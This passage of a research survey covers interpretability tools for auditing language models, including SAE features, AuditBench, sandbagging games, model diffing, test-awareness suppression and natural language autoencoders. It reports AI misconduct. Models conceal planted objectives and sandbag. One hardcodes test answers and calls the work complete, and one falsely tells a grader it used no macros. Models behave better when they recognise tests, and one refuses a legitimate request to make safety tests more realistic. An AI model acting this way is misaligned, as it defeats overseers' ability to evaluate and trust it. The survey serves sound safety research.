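When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, the feature's activation rose substantially with as little as 5% bad data, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. This is good evidence that a feature can reveal a problem before a standard set of questions does, but the researchers already knew which feature to watch.

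Wang and colleagues had also started with a known behaviour, prompts that brought it out, and an automatic grader to recognise it. To see how much this helped, they repeated the ranking using only the training data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 with the largest increases, so an auditor could have found them by reading 100 labels, though she would still have had to notice that they mattered. Wang and colleagues don't know whether the steering step would work without a known behaviour to measure, and they describe their case as relatively straightforward because the bad training was brief and narrow.

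One problem with ranking by change is that training on car advice strengthens features about cars, whether the advice is good or bad. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore compares the model with a second one trained on harmless data from the same subject. If a feature for brakes rises by 3 in both models and a feature for cruelty rises by 0.5 only in the model trained on bad advice, the brakes feature scores 0 and the cruelty feature 0.5. This comparison requires the auditor to know the subject of the suspicious training, which a developer usually would and an outsider might not.

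Auditors may even be able to find the relevant directions in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting a set of persona directions from a model before anyone had trained a misaligned version of it. An auditor could monitor those directions during training, but they would cover only the kinds of character that someone had thought to look for.

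### Using other models as the reference

An auditor without an earlier version of the model could compare it with models from other developers. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one dictionary on the activations of four models at once. When a fifth model arrives, they fit a linear map D that predicts its activation h from the dictionary's feature activations z. The remainder,

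r = h − Dz,

is whatever the four models' shared features can't reproduce. They train a separate SAE on r and look there for anything peculiar to the new model.

In one test, a Mistral model and a Qwen model were given three odd objectives: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The feature for the planted objective ranked first every time, across three random seeds for each model. By comparison, the best matching feature on the Mistral model ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder.

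The difference matters less than it seems, because an auditor can read 12 labels in a few minutes. The ranking was also based on comparing prompts that brought out the objective with prompts that didn't. The models pursued their objectives every time on the first set, so anyone reading those answers would have noticed the dessert. These results are therefore better evidence about separating a planted mechanism from the rest of the model than about discovering unknown behaviours.

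Their result for the unmodified Qwen model is closer to a real discovery. The shared dictionary reconstructed Qwen much less well when Qwen was not among the four models used to train it. The features in the remainder included a group about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order above individual rights. When the researchers turned these down, the share of political prompts that Qwen refused to discuss fell from 100% to 64%, and the share of social questions it framed in terms of law and order fell from 100% to 42%. Answers about cooking, mathematics and other unrelated subjects hardly changed. Nobody had planted this behaviour, but the researchers had chosen to compare political prompts with other prompts, so they already knew roughly where to look.

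The method is also likely to miss faults that all four reference models share. If they all flatter their users, for example, the shared dictionary will probably reproduce flattery well, so flattery won't appear in the remainder. An auditor would need another approach to find a fault common to the whole industry.

### Planting a behaviour and sending in the auditors

To measure discovery fairly, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. Marks and colleagues ran such an "auditing game" in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this objective when questioned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. So people with auditing tools can uncover something that a model has learned to hide, but four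 teams are too few to show how much SAEs contributed compared with the other tools.

People can't play the same auditing game again once they know the answer, so researchers gave auditing tasks to AI agents in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published a few months later. One agent investigated the model from the 2025 game and uncovered its hidden goal. Another wrote tests for particular behaviours, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. A third held hundreds of conversations with a model at the same time and found 7 out of 10 planted behaviours. An agent that only talks to a model is therefore a strong baseline, which features have to improve on to be worth using.

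*AuditBench* measures whether they do. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing a model that had it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. One taught a model to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the other also penalised answers that did. This gave four models per behaviour and 56 in total.

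The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most settings it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
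|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model finish it. Giving the agent these tools did not help, because it seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the audits where text completion was available, the agent never tried it. The agent succeeded more often only when another language model wrote many varied prompts and showed it all the results.

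SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target. The other tools that use a model's internals did better in some cases, but not reliably. On the models trained with documents and given the weaker training against confession, all five internal tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference on the models trained with conversations and given the same training against confession. Where that training was stronger, they averaged between 3 and 4 percentage points below chat alone.

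The tools that use only inputs and outputs also succeeded partly because of how the researchers planted the behaviours. Text completion with a helper found the behaviour in over 80% of audits of the models trained on documents, probably because these models tended to continue a text with something like their training documents. On the models trained with conversations and the stronger method of preventing confession, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. If a dangerous model resembles these, neither SAEs nor the best alternatives would help this agent much.

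### Why the SAEs helped so little

The SAE tool ran 50 general-purpose prompts through the target model and listed the 50 most active features at each token in one layer. Another language model then discarded tokens whose features had no common theme. This design can miss a hidden behaviour in several ways. One of the 14 behaviours, for example, was giving only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. A general prompt would not be expected to activate features related to this, and none of the internal tools helped to find it. The tool also listed the most active features instead of those that had changed since the original Llama model, the comparison that worked for the persona features.

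The SAE tool did help the agent find one behaviour, a scepticism of AI regulation that some models showed when they discussed specific laws. Among the models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. The tool listed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until it noticed the bias.

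If SAEs made no difference, an improvement this large would occur less than 1% of the time. But the researchers picked this case out of 56 models, so the improvement could still be partly luck. The agent also did better with other tools in this case. It succeeded in 14 of 16 audits with activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with prefilling or text completion plus a helper.

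In another case, the audit failed even though the SAE tool found a relevant feature. The target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers to the known tests, then presented this as a complete solution. The tool listed a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agents responded with ordinary puzzles and coding questions and missed the cheating. An agent that knew to look for hardcoded answers could have confirmed them quickly, but it is much harder to get that idea from an accurate but innocent-sounding label.

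Agents also misread evidence that did not come from features. Petri's summaries of one model clearly described its planted behaviour, which was to grow more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation, but the agents mistook this for flattery. Tools could also distract the agents. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone. A more capable agent might make better use of both features and summaries, so the benchmark may underestimate what an expert could do with an SAE.

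*AuditBench* had no tool for reading neurons, so its results don't show whether neurons would have worked better than features. Such a tool would be fairly easy to add. It could run the same 50 prompts, list the most active neurons and show the agent their labels. Choi and colleagues labelled neurons in a smaller Llama model for about 5 cents each. One layer of a 70-billion-parameter model has fewer than 30,000 neurons, so labelling it might cost a couple of thousand dollars.

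Neuron labels might be even worse leads than feature labels, since an agent could easily dismiss a neuron that responds to both programming contests and recipe formats. But an auditor could also rank neurons by how much their activations change, as earlier work on safety neurons did. In the persona experiment, this ranking would show whether a few neurons with clear labels rise along with the toxic persona feature or whether the change is spread over thousands of neurons.

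### Secrets and deliberate underperformance

Cywiński and colleagues tested a narrower kind of discovery, in which the auditor knows what kind of secret the model has but not the secret itself. One group of models gave hints about a secret word, another acted as if it knew whether the user was male or female, and a third followed an encoded instruction. All had learned to deny this knowledge. The auditor was a smaller language model that received the audited model's answer and the results of one tool.

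When the auditor asked about the secret directly, prefilling worked best. The auditor wrote the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, which revealed the user's gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. SAEs usually helped too, but less. A model can refuse to reveal its secret without recalling it, so its activations may not contain the secret. On ordinary questions, where the model had to use what it knew, the internal tools were clearly useful in most settings.

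The auditor also did better with a list of the words closest to a feature's direction than with the feature's label. The word "woman" is direct evidence of the user's gender, but the auditor would have to guess it from a label such as "discussions of personal health". A label can therefore obscure a secret that amounts to a single word. An auditor would probably still need descriptions to find a behaviour such as cheating on tests, which no single word captures.

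Questioning worked much less well on models that underperformed on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had strange habits, such as using too many double negatives. A blue team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and mistaking all three harmless models for sandbaggers.

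The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. The probes correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger, but they also responded to double negatives. In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct example was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, but some harmless models improved too. The team still got only two of the five right.

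Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the game, when they already knew which models should have been caught. They considered SAEs promising but found no strong evidence that they would have changed the result. The game is therefore a reason not to rely on conversation, but it does not show that features would have done better. Much of the difficulty seems to come from concealment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it, and flagged neither of two harmless ones.

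### Comparing models without a dictionary

For the narrowest kinds of training, an auditor may not need a dictionary to find what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after it received special training. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two activations in the middle layer,

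δ = average of (h_after − h_before).

They then translated δ into the words it most resembled, and added it to the model's activations to see what the model would write. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the translated words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web texts had nothing to do with cats.

The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and tested it on 33 models with planted facts, habits or bad advice. With five questions to each model, the agent identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of them. Without any questions, it did so for 82%. An agent that could ask 50 questions but did not have the activation differences did so for 39%.

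So looking inside the model clearly beat questioning it, but the tool was simple subtraction rather than learned features. *AuditBench* included no such tool. An auditor with access to the original model should probably try subtraction first, since it takes little computing power and doesn't depend on a dictionary having the right feature. But a single average may hide a behaviour that depends on a rare trigger, and it combines all the changes into one direction. A dictionary could still help to separate them.

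Simpler methods can also compete with features when the auditor sees only the models' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, they ran the answers through a third model with an SAE and looked for features that were active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. In a simpler method, they had a language model describe the differences between each pair of answers, then grouped similar descriptions.

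They then tested each proposed difference on 500 new prompts. A difference's frequency is the share of prompts where the behaviour appears in at least one answer, and its accuracy is how often the behaviour, when it appears, identifies the right model. The two methods did about equally well on both measures. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the simple method found that the model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". This difference had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts), so an auditor who looked only at common differences would have discarded the most important one.

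The SAE method tended to describe details. It reported that the same model used more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences encouraging harmful actions. The simple method found that the model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68, but the SAE method did not. When comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found that the newer one used more tables, which the researchers confirmed by counting.

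Neither method found the hidden behaviour in a Gemma model that assumed its user was female. Kempf and colleagues later checked the model's answers and found that none stated this assumption. The SAE couldn't help because it was applied to those answers instead of the model's activations. An auditor with access to the activations, as in the secret-keeping experiments, might have found the assumption.

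### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Nearly all of these experiments used behaviours that researchers had planted, and these may be unusually easy to find by examining a model's internals. Minder and colleagues think their method works because every training example shares a subject. A model trained only on documents about cake can reduce its training error by representing cake all the time, so it also represents cake when processing unrelated text. When the researchers removed δ from the activations, the models got worse at predicting their special training data, which is consistent with this explanation.

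Mixing other text into the training data mostly removed the effect. With equal amounts of special training data and ordinary web text, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject of the training. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace even without added text. The 91% success rate therefore applies to models trained on a narrow subject, and a commercial model that learned an unwanted behaviour during months of varied training would probably be much harder to audit.

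Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an earlier draft. They had trained the models with a secret word almost entirely on secret-keeping conversations, and the internal tools worked unrealistically well. They then retrained the models with ten times as many unrelated conversations as secret-keeping ones. *AuditBench* fits the same pattern. The internal tools helped with models trained on documents about their behaviour, but not with models for which half the training conversations were ordinary. The two groups differ in other ways too, so mixing in ordinary conversations may not be the only reason.

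Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. A model that a red team has trained to imitate a weaker one can underperform without reasoning about deception. If a model underperformed deliberately without being trained to, its written reasoning might include a plan that an auditor could read, and its features for tests and deception would perhaps activate too.

Emergent misalignment falls between planted behaviours and those that arise unplanned. The researchers chose the bad advice used in training, but nobody trained the model to recommend robbing banks, and the toxic persona feature pointed to a cause they had not planted. This makes it better evidence that features help auditors than finding a planted dessert brand. However, the training was short and uniform, which probably made the changed features easier to notice.

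Wang and colleagues also found an unintended harmful behaviour. An internal-use version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to comply with every request, sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users who hadn't mentioned it. This appeared in the model's answers to the standard test prompts, so finding it didn't require features or neurons. A tool for examining the model's internals would have been more useful if the model had behaved this way only with users unlike any in the prompts, but the auditor would then also have needed a prompt that activated the right feature.

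## How AI developers use features in pre-release audits

Pre-release audits are more realistic than audits of models with planted behaviours, but auditors cannot check their results against a known answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a testing report released with the model, describes what the company believed was the first pre-release audit of a leading model's internals. The researchers mainly used features to investigate whether the model behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests.

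### Comparing versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version of the model saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed about the same on other saved versions, so the researchers could use the same SAE for all of them. As in OpenAI's persona study, they ranked features by how much their average activation had changed, here between an early version and the final one.

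Among the ten features whose activations had increased most on tests that tempt the model to misbehave, several were related to fake or artificial text. One was active on false statements and made words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely to come next. Others responded to fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. In one set of tests, the researchers found an increase even when they measured activations on the prompts alone, so that increase could not have been a reaction to suspicions that the model wrote in its own answers. Feature activations changed very little on ordinary documents.

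The same lists included features for word fragments and for colons in data files, so a person had to decide which features mattered. This was easier because transcripts from later versions of the model more often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test.

Anthropic also found signs of this change without using a dictionary. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score. The researchers exaggerated the difference between a new model's scores and an older one's:

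amplified score = new + α · (new − old).

With α = 1, a token that scores 3 in the new model and 2 in the old one gets a score of 4. The amplified model mentioned more often than the real one that it was being tested, including in some cases where the real one had not mentioned it.

The feature comparison showed no increase in features for deception or secrecy. Anthropic warned that this does not rule out deception, and a single SAE may also lack the relevant feature.

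### Suppressing the recognition of a test

To find out whether recognising tests affected the model's behaviour, the researchers picked 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Ten were SAE features, including the four above. The other four were steering vectors made from pairs of prompts. For example, they subtracted the activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario". They then repeated the tests while pushing the model's activations away from one direction at a time, at every token.

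| Test | Model mentions a test, normally | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenarios that reward misconduct | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the artificial scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen features. This had a smaller effect on how often the model mentioned tests and led to no misaligned actions. Disturbing the model therefore does not alone explain the increase in misconduct.

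The size of the effect is less certain. The test used only 100 artificial scenarios, so a rate of 1% means one bad response. The highest of 14 results is also likely to overstate the typical effect. Even that rate was lower than the older Claude Sonnet 4's, which was about 11% in these scenarios. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40% of the time, so recognising tests seems to explain little of the newer model's improvement there.

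In a separate experiment, an automated auditor held longer conversations with the model. In one scenario, the model could win a competition more easily by using user data labeled "Do Not Use". It normally left the data alone, but with the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules. Across these conversations, suppression mostly made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions and did not lead it to pursue harmful goals of its own.

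The comparison with random features doesn't rule out the possibility that the chosen directions also affect the model's ethical judgement. A feature that promotes the words "fraud" and "suspicious" might help the model notice wrongdoing, so suppressing it could make the model overlook fraud without changing whether it recognises a test. Anthropic acknowledged that its directions might mix test recognition with ethical judgement but thought this unlikely, partly because the pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. The vector for fictional and real scenarios also increased several kinds of bad behaviour in the longer conversations, which supports Anthropic's view. A better control would be to suppress a feature that responds to fraud but not to tests.

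The researchers also checked whether four of the features predicted how an earlier version of the model would behave without steering. They collected ten answers to each of the 100 artificial scenarios. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance. Steering these features strongly can change the model's behaviour, but they explain little of its normal variation.

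Anthropic did not report comparing the features with neurons or a trained probe. The steering vectors were the closest thing to a simpler baseline, and one of the two directions with the broadest effects in the longer conversations was a steering vector. The dictionary helped the researchers notice the change during training, but they may not have needed it to suppress the model's recognition of tests.

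### What features added to the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case that began when an automated audit found a false statement by the model in a transcript. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491.

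Features for deception were active, so an auditor who relied on the feature labels alone could have reported a deliberate lie. An attribution graph indicated that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result influenced its answer more than the tool's output did. The deception features became active only after it had given the number. Anthropic concluded that the model had not intended to deceive but had registered afterwards that its report was misleading.

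Researchers also used features to investigate why the model refused a user's request to make safety tests more realistic, so that other models would not recognise them as tests. The model said this would undermine safety testing. Since the request was meant to improve the tests, the researchers wondered whether this reason was a pretext. Features for harmful and deceptive requests were already active while the model was reading the prompt, and no additional features for false excuses became active when it answered. This suggests that the model had mistaken the request for a harmful one, although the lack of an active feature for excuses is weak evidence, for the reasons above.

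The researchers also used features to search training transcripts. Features that represent being tested were active for a genuine reason in about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. Some of these transcripts came from broken tasks, such as one that asked the model to prove a false theorem. In most of the transcripts found this way, the model had already written that it might be in a test, so a text search would probably have found many of them too.

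To suppress Opus 4.6's recognition that it was being tested, Anthropic used only steering vectors derived from pairs of prompts. The controls were vectors derived in the same way from pairs unrelated to testing, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Suppressing one of the four test-related vectors moderately increased misbehaviour in conversations with an automated auditor, mostly by making the model more cooperative with misuse. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in the tests of sabotage, blackmail and framing someone for a crime.

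A model may recognise a test without saying so, which is a reason to look beyond transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute, an outside tester, reported that Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.4% for the older Sonnet 4.5. But when the institute showed each model two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 was right 62% of the time.

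This is still difficult to measure through suppression. In the audit of a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that suppressing one of the irrelevant control vectors reduced mentions of testing about as much as suppressing the relevant ones. A model that stops mentioning tests may therefore still recognise them.

In all these audits, Anthropic was reporting on models it was about to release. Outsiders don't have the weights of Claude or the SAEs, so they can't retrain the SAEs with another seed or look for neurons that serve the same function as the features. Claude models also did some of the grading. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 gave transcripts better safety scores when told that Claude had written them, although Opus 4.6 showed very little of this bias.

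OpenAI's work on persona features and Google DeepMind's work on harmful requests were research projects, not release audits, so they don't show how either company uses features before a release.

### Describing an activation in a sentence

In the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic also used an activation oracle, one of the tools that *AuditBench* tested. Researchers usually train an oracle to answer questions about another model's activations, and they can only use questions whose answers they already know, for instance because the answer was in the prompt that produced the activation. The oracle in the Opus 4.6 audit instead wrote a free description of each activation. It appears to be an early form of the tool that *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) later described in full.

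A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same basic aim as an SAE, but its code is a piece of English text instead of a list of feature activations. One copy of the audited model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads z and tries to recover h. Training minimises

L = ‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser has to learn by reinforcement, because nobody can adjust a word by a tiny amount to see whether the error falls. If one description of an activation leaves an error of 0.2 and another leaves 0.5, training makes descriptions like the first more likely.

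This formula doesn't require the text to make sense to a person, so the researchers add two steps to encourage readable text. Before the main training, they train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. During the main training, a penalty limits how far the verbaliser's output drifts from the style of these summaries. The NLAs explained 30% to 40% of the variance in activations after the initial training and 60% to 80% at the end.

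Descriptions from an NLA can lead auditors to a cause they can check. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered in Russian when a user wrote a distressed message in English. The message mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and an SAE feature for Russia was active at that point too. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

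A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview is harder to confirm. The instructions for a programming task forbade macros, a kind of shortcut, but the model used one and added a line to its script claiming that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's output mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it, though the model wrote neither of these things in its own text. Someone reading the script could have spotted the false claim but would have had to guess its purpose.

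Anthropic later used a verbaliser to estimate how common such reasoning was during the training of Opus 4.8. Based on the verbaliser's descriptions, the model seemed to be aware of a grader in about 5% of the sampled episodes and to be trying to exploit a grader in about 0.5%. In its written reasoning, the model speculated about satisfying a grader in unintended ways in only about 0.1% of episodes. These percentages come from different methods, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much the written reasoning leaves out.

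### How researchers check the descriptions

The descriptions contain many false statements. For example, on a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. The rate of false statements did not fall during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

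They also tested whether a description had anything to do with the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, made matching changes to the other words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. The difference,

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description),

is a steering vector. Adding it to the model's activations changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

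In a similar experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty, then steered the model with the resulting vector. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector.

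For the recognition of tests, the researchers took 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and flagged the response if the description of any one of them referred to a test. This rule is sensitive to false alarms. If the descriptions wrongly mention a test at a fraction p of tokens, independently of one another, the chance of flagging a response by mistake is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

That is 5% if p is 0.1%, but 39% if p is 1%. In practice, the method flagged only 2 of 50 real programming conversations, and both were about designing evaluations. It flagged test conversations more often than real ones, even when the model almost never mentioned a test. More realistic prompts led to fewer flags.

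The researchers also gave an NLA to an auditing agent and had it investigate the model from the 2025 auditing game, whose concealed objective was again planted. The agent found the cause of the misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the model's training data.

### The case that descriptions identify without explaining

Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presented the method as "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction does not justify reading the text that way. The reconstructor can recover an activation from text that identifies it, even if the text is wrong about what the activation does in the model.

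One example is a description with two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to recover the activation, deleting the second, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score. If the second claim does improve the reconstruction, it raises the score by moving the reconstructed vector closer to the original, whether or not the claim is true.

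An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues may not settle this question. When they deleted individual statements from the descriptions, removing true ones damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing a false statement on a related subject also did more damage than removing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this to suggest that the reconstructor relies on how close a statement is to the subject, and that removing true statements does more damage because they are usually closer. The experiment also tested only statements about the text the model was reading, not statements about the model's purposes.

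Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that a good reconstruction doesn't prove that a description is true, and advise auditors to confirm anything important by another method. Šekrst and Geld reply that such confirmation is hardest where auditors most need it. Researchers could look for faulty training data to explain the Russian answers, but they can't observe whether a model believes it is being tested. The comparisons of tests with real conversations show that something in the model tracks the difference, but it could be a belief about being tested or a response to artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark.

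This objection also applies to the features in Sonnet 4.5. A feature for fake content could become more active on an artificial scenario without the model concluding that it was in a test. But a feature keeps the same direction from one text to the next, so auditors can test its label repeatedly and learn how far to trust it. An NLA writes a new description for every activation, so it is harder to establish how reliable its descriptions are. Šekrst and Geld suggest using the researchers' own editing method as a routine check. If changing a claim about the model's purpose doesn't alter the reconstruction, the score is not evidence for that claim. If it does, an auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

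Other studies also distinguish between identifying an activation and describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar tool. The tool's descriptions could be used to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. Yet simple linear probes, which had also outperformed SAE features at detection, classified the same activations better.

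The two halves of an NLA may also develop a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that this happened consistently in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth. The verbaliser made false statements that the reconstructor used to recover the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of private codes in their NLAs, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction. But these tests would miss some codes. If the verbaliser always mentioned a king when the activation represented deception, a French translation would still mention a king, and the reconstructor could still recover the activation.

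Even a true description may tell an auditor little that she couldn't get from the text. A language model given only the original text would probably do well on most of the tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore sets out tests of knowledge that a model can't or won't state when asked. One test uses English essays by people with nine different native languages. The researchers ask the model for the writer's native language in 32 ways, to check whether it can answer from the essay. If it can't and the descriptions reveal the answer, the NLA has provided information that the researchers couldn't get by asking the model.

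### Whether the choice of unit disappears

An auditor using an NLA doesn't have to choose between neurons and features, but other choices still affect what she learns. The NLA describes the whole residual stream at one layer and one token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model, so their NLAs may miss information that is present only at other depths. The verbaliser's description is also selective, and its style is learned from another model's summaries. The auditor can't trace a sentence in the description back to a particular part of the activation.

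*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) keeps the feature as the unit of analysis and changes only the labeling method. It trains a language model to describe a feature from its decoder direction, without showing the model any text that activates the feature. An auditor can still ablate or steer the labeled feature, whereas with an NLA she has to edit the description and compute a direction from the edit.

How much this matters depends on how the auditor uses the description. It is easier to read than a list of 50 feature labels when she is looking for ideas, but she still needs smaller units, such as features, to explain a behaviour. In the case of the rigged tool, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, but the researchers used a graph of features to trace how that result had outweighed the tool's 492.
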